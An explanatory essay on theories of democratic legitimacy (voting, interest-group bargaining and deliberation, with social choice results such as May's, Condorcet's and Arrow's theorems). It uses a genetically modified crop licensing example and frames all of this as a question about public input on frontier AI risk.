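# Discursive, aggregative and interest-based democracy: which can make public input on frontier AI risk legitimate?

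## Three accounts of what makes a public decision legitimate

Democratic theory is largely the study of when people ought to accept a collective decision they disagree with. Different theorists have argued that they should when the decision comes from a vote that counts everyone equally, a fair bargain between organised interests, or open reasoning among equals. Most of these theorists had elections and legislatures in mind, but their disagreement applies equally to technical decisions in which a government or a company decides how much risk other people will live with.

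Suppose a seed company has genetically modified oilseed rape to survive a weedkiller and wants a ministry's permission to sell the seed. Farmers who would buy it expect cheaper weeding. Organic growers fear that its pollen will drift into their fields and make them lose their certification. Some ecologists worry about the birds that feed on weed seeds, and many people who live nowhere near the crop do not want to eat the oil. The ministry would like to hear from the public before it decides, so it must work out what kind of input to seek.

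On the *aggregative conception*, a decision is legitimate when it combines people's preferences or judgements by a fair rule, usually a vote that counts each person equally. So the ministry would hold a referendum or, more cheaply, commission a poll. Nobody has to say why they are for or against. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2004) describes a second version, in which officials take note of people's preferences but put them through an analytic filter such as cost-benefit analysis. The ministry's economists might estimate what shoppers would pay to avoid the oil and compare that with what farmers would save. Officials may correct a preference that rests on misinformation, but still nobody has to justify their preferences.

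The *interest-based conception* starts from the observation that the people in this story want different things and probably will continue to. It treats politics as a contest or bargain between people and groups pursuing their own interests, and a decision as legitimate when the terms are fair. The ministry would bring together the seed company, the farmers' union, the organic growers, the supermarkets and the conservation groups, and let them negotiate. They might agree on a bare strip around each field and a fund to compensate organic growers whose harvest fails a purity test, without anyone changing their mind. The ministry has to watch who is included in the negotiation and whether some parties have far more to trade than others.

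A ministry that held the *discursive conception*, which most of the literature calls deliberative, would require all these people to try to persuade one another. On this view, a decision is legitimate when it results from free public reasoning among equals, or when such reasoning could justify it. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas did much to develop the idea. An organic grower has no reason to accept the argument "It would raise our profits", but might accept "It would let farmers spray less often" if that is true, so the participants would then discuss whether it is. The ministry could hold open hearings or convene a mini-public, which is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss the issue and report.

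People who hold these views would also read the same evidence differently. Suppose a sound poll finds 58 per cent of adults against the crop. Someone with an aggregative view would treat that as close to an answer. Someone with an interest-based view would want to know how much each side minds, since the other 42 per cent may include every farmer whose living depends on the seed. A deliberative democrat would want to know what reasons the 58 per cent would give those farmers.

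### Arguing, bargaining and voting

The three accounts differ in whether the process takes people's preferences as given or helps to form them, and in whether the group turns many opinions into one decision by counting, bargaining or arguing.

The first question is central to *The Market and the Forum*, an influential essay by the political theorist Jon Elster (1986). It contrasts a politics whose decisive act is private, the secret ballot, with one whose decisive act is public debate. In the private kind, people bring fixed and opposed interests and can at best reach a good compromise, while in the public kind, debate is meant to change what people want. The title refers to the difference between shoppers, whose choices mainly affect themselves, and citizens, whose choices also affect others. Buying the oil is a shopper's choice, but deciding whether anyone may grow the crop is a citizen's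 choice because it affects other people.

The aggregative and interest-based conceptions agree on this question, which is why many authors treat them as one. They differ on the second question. In his Collège de France lectures, *Les décisions collectives*, Elster (2009) argued that there are only three elementary forms of collective decision: arguing, bargaining and voting. He counts a form as elementary if a group could use it to reach a decision without relying, even indirectly, on another form. Haggling at a flea market passes this test, as does a ballot among people who have never exchanged a word. Elster rejects a fourth candidate, which Philippe Urfalino had called "apparent consensus", where the chair of a meeting announces that a proposal seems to have support and nobody objects. He argues that this silence differs from submission to a dictator only because someone could have objected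 or called for a vote, so the form depends on arguing or voting.

For Elster, to argue is to give reasons for a claim about facts or about what ought to happen. Speakers who openly appeal to their own interest are bargaining instead. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, a critical study of Elster's work, explains that bargainers rely on threats and promises, which depend on the other parties believing that the bargainer can carry them out away from the table. Someone who argues claims to be right, and that claim is judged by its validity. Elster's own example is the Philadelphia convention of 1787, where the small American states won two Senate seats each, the same as the large ones, by threatening to leave. The other states only had to find the threat credible. Similarly, a supermarket chain that refuses to stock the new oil is bargaining. An ecologist who tells the ministry that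 skylarks will starve is arguing, and evidence that the skylarks are well fed would refute her.

| Conception | Preferences | Route to a decision | What the ministry would organise | Source of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | Taken as given | Counting | A referendum, a poll or a cost-benefit analysis | A fair rule for combining views |
| Interest-based | Taken as given | Bargaining | Talks between the affected groups | Fair terms for the contest |
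| Discursive | Formed or revised in discussion | Arguing, often with a vote at the end | Open hearings or a mini-public | Reasons that free and equal people could accept |

As Elster notes, all three forms usually occur together in any fairly complex decision, and people trade votes and arguments as readily as anything else.

The table also leaves open who the public is. Elster distinguishes the people who take a decision from the people who live under it, and observes that modern societies are strongly drawn to making the two groups either identical, as in a referendum, or entirely separate, as with a jury and a defendant. A panel of citizens with no land and no shares would suit someone who favours separate groups, while organic growers would probably prefer identical ones.

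### Whether voting belongs to deliberation

The last cell of the "route" column does not show a difference in usage that can confuse newcomers. Gutmann and Thompson present aggregative theories as the leading rivals of deliberative democracy, but they also say that deliberation has to end in a decision and does not itself supply a procedure for reaching one. They accept voting, executive orders and even bargaining between groups, provided that people have justified the use of the method in a deliberative forum at some point.

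Other authors include voting from the start. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) distinguishes a purely aggregative model, a purely deliberative one in which talk leads directly to consensus or compromise, and a mixed one in which people talk and then vote. He thinks the purely deliberative model is unrealistic because very few organisations manage to decide by consensus (the Quakers are the usual example). In *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, Miller (2003) contrasts aggregating preferences with discussion that leads to an agreed judgement, but he too leaves room for decision rules inside a deliberative setting. Jane Mansbridge goes further in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, defending bargaining and negotiation, as well as voting, as legitimate democratic methods.

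A single decision can combine elements of these accounts, as in a case that Gutmann and Thompson describe. In the early 1990s Oregon had to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost-benefit calculation. The list put capping a tooth far above removing an appendix, which caused an outcry. The commission then sponsored community meetings rather than a survey, because its members judged that public opinion on so complex a matter was unformed and would change with the wording of the questions. It revised the list in light of what it heard and sent it to the legislature. Legislators voted, and also found more money once they saw what they would have to cut.

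Gutmann and Thompson count this as a qualified success for deliberation but concede that the poor citizens with the most at stake were missing from the process. Their account doesn't make clear how much of the improvement came from the meetings and how much from the outcry. The case still illustrates the point about usage, since the process began with an aggregative method, discussion changed the proposal, and a majority vote settled it.

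Aggregative and discursive democracy can both use a vote, but they differ in what gives the result its authority. In the aggregative view, the authority comes from the count, whatever the voters had in mind. In the discursive view, it comes from the reasons people exchanged beforehand, and the vote only ends a discussion that cannot go on forever.

### Normative and perceived legitimacy

The word "legitimate" has two senses. *Normative legitimacy* is a decision's rightful claim to acceptance or obedience. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether the people affected regard the decision as rightful or fair, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* makes the same distinction between normative and descriptive concepts.

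Actual and perceived legitimacy can differ. The ministry might run scrupulous hearings that most people distrust because it lied about food safety ten years earlier. Or it might fix the result of a consultation in advance and still leave everyone content. Perceived legitimacy still matters morally. Song points out in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that a regime without broad support is prone to deadlock, instability and possibly violence, and that citizens' attitudes include their beliefs about whether the state's rule is morally appropriate. But a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents call a process fair is evidence of what they think of it, and it takes a further argument to establish a right to decide.

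That further argument can appeal to the procedure or to the outcome. The clearest illustrations come from voting theory. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. As List sets them out, the rule must accept any pattern of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively to votes, so that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. Matters get harder with more than two options, as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows. May's argument for majority rule is procedural, so it holds whether or not the crop is safe.

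Condorcet's jury theorem gives an outcome-based case for majority rule. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking it. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three voters is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 per cent, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. List cautions that voters' independence and better-than-even reliability are both hard to achieve in practice.

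Deliberative democrats divide along the same line. According to Gutmann and Thompson, some value discussion only as a means to better policies, while others also value it as an expression of respect among citizens. In *Democratic Reason*, Landemore (2008) defends combining inclusive discussion with majority rule on the basis of outcomes, arguing that together they give a group its best chance of finding the better answer within a given context and set of values. Defenders of a negotiated settlement can also make either kind of claim, saying that nobody was shut out or that each side kept what it cared about most.

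### Why technical questions are hard

A decision about a crop involves disputed facts, such as how far the pollen travels or what ten seasons of the weedkiller do to the soil. Evidence on such points rarely compels agreement. Elster gives the example of jurors who know that a murder weapon lay in plain view. One reasons that a guilty man would have hidden it, and another that he left it there so that people would reason that way. Experts may also disagree about the facts. Sometimes, Elster adds, nobody has expertise on a question that somebody still has to decide.

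The decision also involves value judgements that field trials can't settle, such as how many skylarks it is acceptable to lose for cheaper oil. The people involved also know very unequal amounts, since the company ran the trials and holds the data, while the shopper may have read an article.

In practice these difficulties occur together. A "no" vote in the referendum may express a belief that the oil is poisonous, which evidence could overturn, or a dislike of one company owning the seed, which evidence could not. The count combines the two. Negotiators can agree on the width of a bare strip, but their agreement does not ensure that the strip will contain the pollen. People who reason together can at least try to separate facts from values, but those who cannot read the trial data must rely on someone else's account of it. Gutmann and Thompson think citizens may properly rely on experts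 if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and if citizens have independent grounds for trusting them, such as a good track record or a system in which other experts have reason to check their work.

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse or loss of control. It raises all of these difficulties at once. The companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence and have written many of the risk thresholds, the stated levels of risk or capability beyond which developers are not to build or release a system without further safeguards. The people who would be harmed could live anywhere. Companies, researchers and campaigners have begun to gather public input on AI through polls, consultations and citizens' panels. The authority this input can give a decision about risk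 depends on which of the three conceptions one accepts.

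## Counting votes and bargaining between interests, 1942 to 1982

The interest-based conception took its modern form in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), in which the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine of democracy. According to that doctrine, there is a common good, the people have a will that aims at it, and elected representatives carry out that will. Schumpeter thought that argument cannot resolve people's disagreements about ultimate values, and that even people who all want good health will disagree about vaccination. He also thought that the typical citizen puts less effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He concluded that politicians and advertisers manufacture much of what passes for the people's will.

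Schumpeter's alternative treats democracy as a method for choosing rulers. Leaders compete for votes much as firms compete for customers, the winners govern, and voters can dismiss them at the next election. Between elections, Schumpeter thought voters should leave their representatives alone and not even bombard them with letters. If a minister approved the modified oilseed rape, a follower of Schumpeter would call the approval legitimate because the minister's party had won an open contest for office, and would see no need for the ministry to consult anyone about the crop.

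But an election settles thousands of questions at once, and few people choose a government for its policy on a minor issue such as rapeseed. The American political scientists known as pluralists therefore studied what happens between elections. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), described politics as a continual contest among groups that press claims on one another and on officials. Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that majorities rarely rule on specific policies, but that elections force leaders to attend to many minorities. He thought any active and legitimate group had a good chance of making itself heard at some point. Dahl then studied New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961) and found that resources were unequal but no single elite held all of them. Different people had influence over party nominations, urban redevelopment and schools.

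Pluralists also explained why losers accept losing. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) summarises their argument that people in a varied society belong to many groups that cut across one another. An organic grower may also belong to the farmers' union and a birdwatching society, so her opponent on pollen may be her ally on farm subsidies. These ties moderate her demands and tactics, and she wins on some issues even if she loses on others. On this account, the contest is legitimate because it is open and nobody loses all the time.

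The economist Mancur Olson raised the most damaging objection in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups whose members each have a small stake often fail to organise, because each member can benefit from lobbying without contributing. Suppose approval of the crop earns the seed company £10 million and costs ten million shoppers £2 each. The shoppers together lose twice what the company gains, but hardly any of them will travel to a meeting over £2, while the company has good reason to hire a lawyer. Truman had a partial answer. He thought unorganised people were a potential group, and that officials who seriously harmed their interests would give them a reason to organise. That prospect may restrain a ministry from gross abuses, but a loss of £2 is unlikely to make anyone organise.

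The aggregative conception differs from the interest-based one because a ballot gives each shopper and each director of the seed company one vote, regardless of their power to organise, hire lawyers or threaten to leave.

### Three arguments for majority rule

Majority rule is the usual way to give people equal weight. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual views into collective ones, offers three arguments for using it to choose between two options. The first is May's theorem, which has four conditions: universal domain, anonymity (equal treatment of voters), neutrality (equal treatment of options) and positive responsiveness.

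Any rival rule violates at least one of the theorem's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Giving farmers two votes each violates anonymity. Requiring two thirds of voters to approve the crop violates neutrality, because it favours refusal. Requiring two thirds for either decision, and declaring a tie otherwise, violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote may leave the tie in place.

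A cautious ministry might well reject the neutrality condition, as courts deliberately do when they presume a defendant innocent. If a wrongly approved crop would spread its genes permanently, while the ministry could approve a wrongly refused one next year, there is a respectable case for requiring more than a bare majority for approval. May's theorem is not an argument against that requirement, because it assumes neutrality.

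Condorcet's jury theorem applies when one of the two answers is correct, for instance on whether the crop harms bees. The chance that a majority of 101 independent voters is right is the sum of C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for every k from 51 to 101, where p is each voter's chance of being right and C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The majority's chance of being right is about 0.98 when p = 0.6, but only about 0.16 when p = 0.45. A widespread misconception about a technical subject could easily lower p by that much.

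Independence is just as demanding. It means that, given the true answer, one person's vote carries no information about how anyone else will vote. Suppose instead that the 101 voters take their opinions from three newspapers with 34, 34 and 33 readers, and that each paper is independently right 60 per cent of the time. Any two papers make a majority, so the majority is right with probability 0.648, the same as if only three people had voted. Likewise, if every voter relies on one field trial that has a 10 per cent chance of misleading them all, adding voters cannot raise the group's reliability above roughly 90 per cent.

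It is also hard to know when to trust the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Franz Dietrich's argument that nobody can have evidence for both of Condorcet's original assumptions at once, even when both are true. So a ministry could not claim from a large majority alone that the crop is safe. It would need separate reasons to think that voters were competent and had not all made the same mistake.

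The Rae-Taylor theorem shows that majority rule maximises every voter's expected utility, even when there is no correct answer. It assumes that each voter gets a utility of 1 if the decision matches his or her preference and 0 if it doesn't, and that beforehand each voter is equally likely to prefer either option. The result holds because a rule that sides with the larger group satisfies more people than one that sides with the smaller, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in.

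Those ones and zeros give everyone the same stake. Suppose 60 people mildly dislike the crop and would each lose 1 unit of utility if it were approved, while 41 farmers would each gain 3. Refusal wins the vote by 60 to 41, but approval would produce 123 units of benefit and 60 of harm. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total utility weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake.

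Such weights would give the farmers more say than other citizens, and someone would have to measure each person's stake, which people have an incentive to exaggerate. Bargaining partly avoids this problem because people show how much they care by what they give up. But a rich company can give up more than a poor grower who cares just as much, so the outcome reflects wealth as well as how much people care.

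### A cycle among 99 voters

All three arguments apply to a choice between two options, but the ministry has at least three. It could ban the crop, license it to approved growers under conditions, or let anyone sell it freely. Suppose 99 voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 environmentalists | Ban | License | Free sale |
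| 33 arable farmers | License | Free sale | Ban |
| 33 small seed merchants | Free sale | Ban | License |

The merchants' first choice is to sell the seed themselves. Their second is that nobody sells it, because they expect a licensing scheme to hand the market to the one company that can afford the paperwork.

In pairwise votes, a ban beats licensing by 66 to 33 because the environmentalists and the merchants prefer it. Licensing beats free sale by 66 to 33 with the support of the environmentalists and the farmers. But free sale beats a ban by the same margin, because the farmers and the merchants prefer it. Every option therefore loses to another, and the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each of the 99 people ranks the options consistently. Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century. If the merchants had ranked licensing second rather than last, preferences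 would have been single-peaked along a line from ban to free sale, and no cycle could have occurred.

A committee that holds only two votes may not notice the cycle. If the chair puts a ban against licensing and then the winner against free sale, free sale wins. If she starts with free sale against a ban, licensing wins the second vote, and if she starts with licensing against free sale, the ban wins. The option she saves for last always wins, so an official who knows the groups' preferences can decide the policy by setting the order of the votes.

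The voters may see what she is doing. Under the first running order, sincere voting leads to free sale, which the environmentalists like least. They can instead vote for licensing in the first round, even though they prefer the ban. Licensing then beats the ban and goes on to beat free sale, which gives them their second choice instead of their third.

### Arrow's five conditions

Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) how limited the alternatives to pairwise voting are. He asked which rules could turn everyone's ranking of the options into a ranking for the group while meeting five conditions, and proved that none can when there are three or more options. The table draws on List's account of what a group loses by dropping each condition.

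| Condition | What it requires | The cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings | The rule breaks down when people disagree in certain ways |
| Ordering | The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles | Some options go unranked, or there may be no best option |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | The group sometimes overrules a unanimous preference |
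| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Opinions about a third option can reverse the result, which makes it less transparent and open to strategic voting |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's strict preferences always prevail | One person can decide everything |

By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule meets all five of his conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets four but fails the ordering condition, because it does not always rank the options consistently.

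The standard proof uses the same pattern of preferences as the crop example. A group is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. The proof takes any decisive group with at least two members and divides it in two. One part gets the environmentalists' ranking, the other gets the farmers', and anyone outside the group gets the merchants'. Everyone in the decisive group prefers licensing to free sale, so society must too.

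If society prefers licensing to a ban, the "farmers" have prevailed alone on that pair. If it does not, it ranks a ban at least as high as licensing. It also ranks licensing above free sale, so consistency requires it to rank a ban above free sale, which only the "environmentalists" want. Either way, part of the original group has prevailed alone on one pair. Independence means that this part would prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third option, and a further step extends its power to every pair. Repeating the division shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

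Anyone who rejects Arrow's conclusion has to reject at least one of his conditions, which he called value judgements rather than self-evident truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) discusses objections to each. One is that universal domain is unreasonable where officials know that some preferences won't arise. James Buchanan objected to the ordering condition because a society is not a person and need not have the consistent preferences of one. Yet weakening that condition helps little. Allan Gibbard proved that if a society's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, any rule that meets the other conditions gives every member of some group a veto.

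Spurious unanimity is a difficult case even for weak Pareto. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances, so their agreement is poor evidence that they should fight. A unanimous vote for the crop could have the same defect if the farmers expected it to fail on their neighbours' land and the neighbours expected the reverse.

Practical voting rules violate independence more often than the other conditions. With three options, for example, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the 99-voter cycle, every option gets 99 points, a three-way tie. Suppose instead that 51 voters rank licensing first, a ban second and free sale last, while 48 rank a ban first, licensing second and free sale last. Licensing wins with 150 points to the ban's 147. If the 48 moved free sale above licensing, the ban would still have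 147 points but licensing would fall to 102 and lose, even though no voter had changed their mind about whether licensing is better than a ban.

The 48 could therefore win by pretending to like free sale. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is general. If a rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner and can pick at least three different options, then either it is a dictatorship or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

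The result doesn't establish that people will do so. The 48 have to know roughly how the others will vote, and under some rules working out the best false ranking is computationally very hard. Also, not every strategic vote is objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election to keep out George W. Bush. Their votes truthfully expressed their preference for Gore over Bush.

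### Riker's attack on the will of the people

William Riker, who founded an influential school of political science at the University of Rochester, concluded from these theorems in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the people have no collective will for policy to follow. He was arguing against populism, by which he meant the ideal that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy" (quoted in Econlib's *What Is Populism?*).

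Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, separates two strands of Riker's argument. The first, from Arrow, is that different reasonable rules can produce different results from the same preferences, and no neutral test picks out the right rule, so the outcome depends as much on the rule as on the voters. Riker called such outcomes arbitrary, meaning that they need not reflect what voters want, not that they are random. The second strand concerns manipulation. Strategic voters and agenda-setters can distort any result, so nobody can tell from a result what sincere voting would have produced.

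Riker concluded from mathematical results by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield that the trouble was common in politics. When the public disagrees about two issues at once, such as the width of the bare strip around each field and the size of the compensation fund, typically no policy beats all others in a majority vote, and a carefully chosen sequence of votes can lead from a moderate policy to an extreme one.

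Riker still supported elections. His "liberal" defence of voting requires only that citizens can remove officials who govern badly, which brings him close to Schumpeter. He relied mainly on constitutional limits on government to protect against popular excess, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reprints. One objection is that arbitrary elections would remove good officials along with bad ones. Dowding answers that the threat of removal can still discipline officials if bad ones are more likely to lose than good ones. On Riker's view, a referendum on the crop could not reveal the people's will, but voters could still remove a careless minister at the next election.

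Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected in 1986 that Riker had misdescribed his opponents. A populist can treat the vote as imperfect evidence of the common good, much as a verdict is evidence of guilt, rather than as the definition of the general will. Evidence may narrow the possibilities without selecting one, so an occasional cycle does not refute this view. This answers the first strand of Riker's argument well, but the second less well. As Mackie points out, if manipulation could produce any outcome, the vote would not be even imperfect evidence.

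In 1983 the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that cycles are a good thing. He wrote that they should be common in a society with many cross-cutting groups, and that they give every loser a reason to stay loyal. The merchants who lose on free sale this year may win on the same question next year, even if nobody's preferences change. On the older pluralist view, they could only hope to win on a different question.

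Mackie replies that if any minority can win through a cycle, the result will sometimes be a policy that most people strongly oppose, and this will anger more people than the hope of winning consoles. Miller noted that strategic voters tend to keep outcomes near the centre of opinion. But then extreme minorities have no real prospect of winning through a cycle, and the supposed benefit mostly disappears.

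The more direct reply is that cycles seldom happen. Early estimates were based on an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally likely. Mackie notes that cycles are most probable under this assumption, and that with any departure from it they become less likely as the electorate grows. Real people live in the same world and share some concerns, so their rankings are correlated. When researchers have measured actual voters' preferences, they have found either no cycles or trivial ones. For the same reason, Mackie argues in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, reasonable voting rules usually agree in practice, even though theorists can construct examples in which they don't.

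Riker's best-known historical case is the American presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won against three opponents. Voters had not ranked the candidates, so Riker estimated their rankings. His estimates contained a cycle among Lincoln, Stephen Douglas and John Bell, and any of the three could have won, depending on the voting rule. Mackie reworked the case and disagreed. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), he concluded that Douglas would have won under pairwise comparison, the Borda count and approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

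Both reconstructions depend on guesses about voters' second and third choices. If Mackie's is right, the fault lay with a system that counted only first choices, and a democrat needn't defend that system. Still, that system was used, and it elected a different president from the one the alternatives would have chosen.

Mackie examined the other alleged cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Riker and his school had found only a dozen or so examples of successful agenda manipulation. For each, Mackie argued that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it was very weak. He also found that some strategic voters were open about what they were doing. When Congress debated school aid in 1957, a desegregation amendment threatened to sink the bill, and several natural supporters of the amendment openly announced that they would not vote for it because they wanted to save the aid.

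Dowding considers this historical work the best part of the book. He also accepts Mackie's point that Riker's position undermines itself, because an agenda-setter can manipulate a vote only if she knows fairly well what people want, which means their preferences are not hidden.

Dowding is less persuaded by Mackie's defence of the Borda count, and his example shows why the choice of rule still matters. Five business academics and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. With six options, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25, because the theologians rank beer last. The organiser, who wants alcohol, adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The theologians rank these below beer, so beer gains points and wins by 61 to 56. They can make coffee win again by insincerely ranking beer last.

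Even without such tricks, Dowding doubts that any ranking can capture how urgently the theologians want to avoid alcohol. He would protect them with a right rather than a better voting rule. An organic grower who could lose her certification might ask for similar protection.

The critics have shown that Riker generalised too far. When voters' preferences follow a familiar pattern, a ballot will usually have an intelligible result, and several sensible voting rules will agree on it. But the evidence for this comes largely from elections and opinion data, where voters have parties and long experience to guide them. On an unfamiliar technical question with several options, their preferences may be less settled and less alike, and whoever drafts the ballot has more room to affect the result.

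### The case for equal votes

The strongest claim for aggregation begins with equality, and doesn't depend on majorities being wise or on the people having a single will. Mackie cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that a democratic voting rule gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. David Estlund points out that equality cannot be the whole case, because picking one citizen at random to decide each question would also treat people equally. Mackie answers that a vote should also find the centre of opinion, the choice closest to those of the most people, and that a random citizen's choice may be far from it.

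Transparency is another advantage of voting, at least with a simple rule and two options. Anyone can understand why 58 votes beat 42, and rival parties can watch the count. Outsiders have much more trouble checking whether a bargain was fair or whether the better argument prevailed at a hearing. Complicated voting rules are less transparent, as the Borda examples show.

A secret ballot also gives no advantage to articulate people. The seed company can send a barrister and a toxicologist to a public hearing. A farm worker who has sprayed fields for thirty years may distrust the crop but be unable to explain why in terms that would impress a panel. She doesn't have to explain herself in the polling booth, and her vote counts as much as the barrister's. This protects her from condescension, but it also gives careless votes the same weight as careful ones.

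The careless votes matter most when the majority is wrong about the facts. Mackie holds that the majority's decision should still stand if people disagree reasonably and in good faith. Saying that the side with the right answer should decide doesn't help, because people disagree about which side that is. Both sides think they are right, and so would any expert appointed to choose between them.

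## Legitimacy through public reasoning, 1980 to 1996

Defenders of the equal vote had explained how to treat people who disagree, but they took the disagreement as given. In the 1980s a number of philosophers and political scientists began to ask how people form the opinions they vote on, and whether an unexamined opinion can give a decision much authority. The American political scientist Joseph Bessette had coined the phrase "deliberative democracy" in 1980. In *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund (1993) described it as an emerging ideal that had taken root mainly in law and philosophy. Its opponents tended to be people who applied the methods of economics to politics.

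### Elster on given preferences

Jon Elster's *The Market and the Forum* contains the best-known early case against taking people's preferences as given and counting them. One of his arguments is that if people vote strategically by misreporting their preferences, the winner might be an option that everyone likes less than one of the losers, which would be hard to call the common good.

Elster thought that even an honestly reported preference could be poor grounds for a decision. His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. An economist who looks only at the fox's preferences finds no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour because he can't have them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him.

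The ministry could make the same mistake with its oilseed rape. If organic growers had watched neighbouring countries license similar crops for ten years, many might conclude that they could not stop this one either, and some might come to feel that a little stray pollen never mattered much. A poll might then find that few growers object. If the ministry cited that poll to support a licence, it would be relying on indifference that arose because growers expected the licence to be granted.

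Elster lists other influences that can distort preferences, including the appeal of forbidden things, the wish to fit in and a craving for novelty. He admits that he cannot define an undistorted preference, and compares it to good judgement, which some people clearly have although nobody can define it. Some preferences also have objectionable content, such as spite. These defects matter because voters, unlike shoppers, impose their preferences on others. Elster concludes that counting preferences might stop neighbours from dumping rubbish in one another's gardens, but not from leaving it to future generations.

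Elster also raises the obvious objection that someone would have to separate the good preferences from the bad. A ministry that could dismiss growers' opinions as "adaptive" could dismiss any opinion it disliked. He answers that people may correct their own preferences if they have to defend them in public. Speakers at a hearing have to appeal to the common good, and if they do this for long enough they may come to care about it, much as Pascal thought that people who practised religion without believing would come to believe.

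Elster doubted that last step. There are usually several ways to serve the common good, and each gives some group an extra benefit. That group will be tempted to believe any theory on which its preferred way is the only one. The seed company's directors may sincerely think that only their crop can reduce spraying. Elster also warned that people in a group can reinforce one another's errors, whereas the errors of people who vote alone may partly cancel out. He still favoured public discussion but thought its quality would depend on the design of the institutions around it.

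### Manin on how people form a will

In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), the French political theorist Bernard Manin asked what follows if people have no settled preferences to count. He began with a problem that Rousseau shares with many liberals. If people are free, it seems that only a law they have all willed can bind them. Since they never all will the same law, theorists let the majority's will stand for everyone's. Manin regarded this as a fiction, because the outvoted minority did not will the law.

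He traced the problem to the assumption that each person has a definite will before the decision. Rousseau wanted citizens to make up their minds without talking to each other. But when a new question comes up, most people know only some of the relevant facts and want several things that may conflict. A shopper might want cheap food, less spraying and thriving small farms. She may not notice that the crop could give her the first two at the expense of the third until she hears a farmer and an ecologist argue about it.

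If people form their wills during discussion, a theory of legitimacy cannot start from the wills they had beforehand. Manin therefore located legitimacy in the process that forms the will, "that is, deliberation itself" (quoted in *Less than meets the eye*, Saward's 2000 critical study of the deliberative theorists). For Manin, a law is legitimate when it results from the deliberation of all, even though it does not express the will of all.

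Manin did not expect deliberation to end in unanimity, because a reasonable person can hear out a political argument, unlike a proof, and remain unconvinced. The vote shows which arguments convinced more people, and the minority can at least say that others had to listen to its case. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Manin recommended organised debates for and against a proposal, partly because they treat the minority with respect. An outvoted organic grower may appreciate that respect and still not see why she should accept the pollen. Manin's account gives her less reason to resent the decision, but the majority may have been persuaded by a bad argument.

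### Cohen's ideal procedure

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, tried to say what good deliberation would be like. He described an ideal procedure with four features:

- **Free.** The participants treat only the results of their deliberation, and the conditions that make it possible, as binding, and they can act on what they decide.
- **Reasoned.** They give reasons for and against each proposal, and nothing except the strength of those reasons affects the outcome.
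- **Equal.** The rules give everyone the same standing to make proposals, raise objections and take part in the decision, and nobody's wealth or power outside the room improves their chances inside it.
- **Aimed at consensus.** They look for reasons that could persuade everyone who is committed to acting on the result.

Cohen then used the procedure as a test. An outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if free and equal people could reach a reasoned agreement on it.

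Cohen's argument for requiring reasons starts from the fact that people have different aims. Someone who wants others to agree to a proposal has to find a consideration that they can also recognise. Anyone who can't find one may drop the proposal or even stop wanting it. Cohen also thought that people who got used to giving reasons would become more committed to doing so and less inclined to misrepresent their views. Saward thinks this rests on "hope rather than conviction". Like John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Cohen's starting point, Cohen held that bargaining among interest groups would not suit a just society even if the terms were fair.

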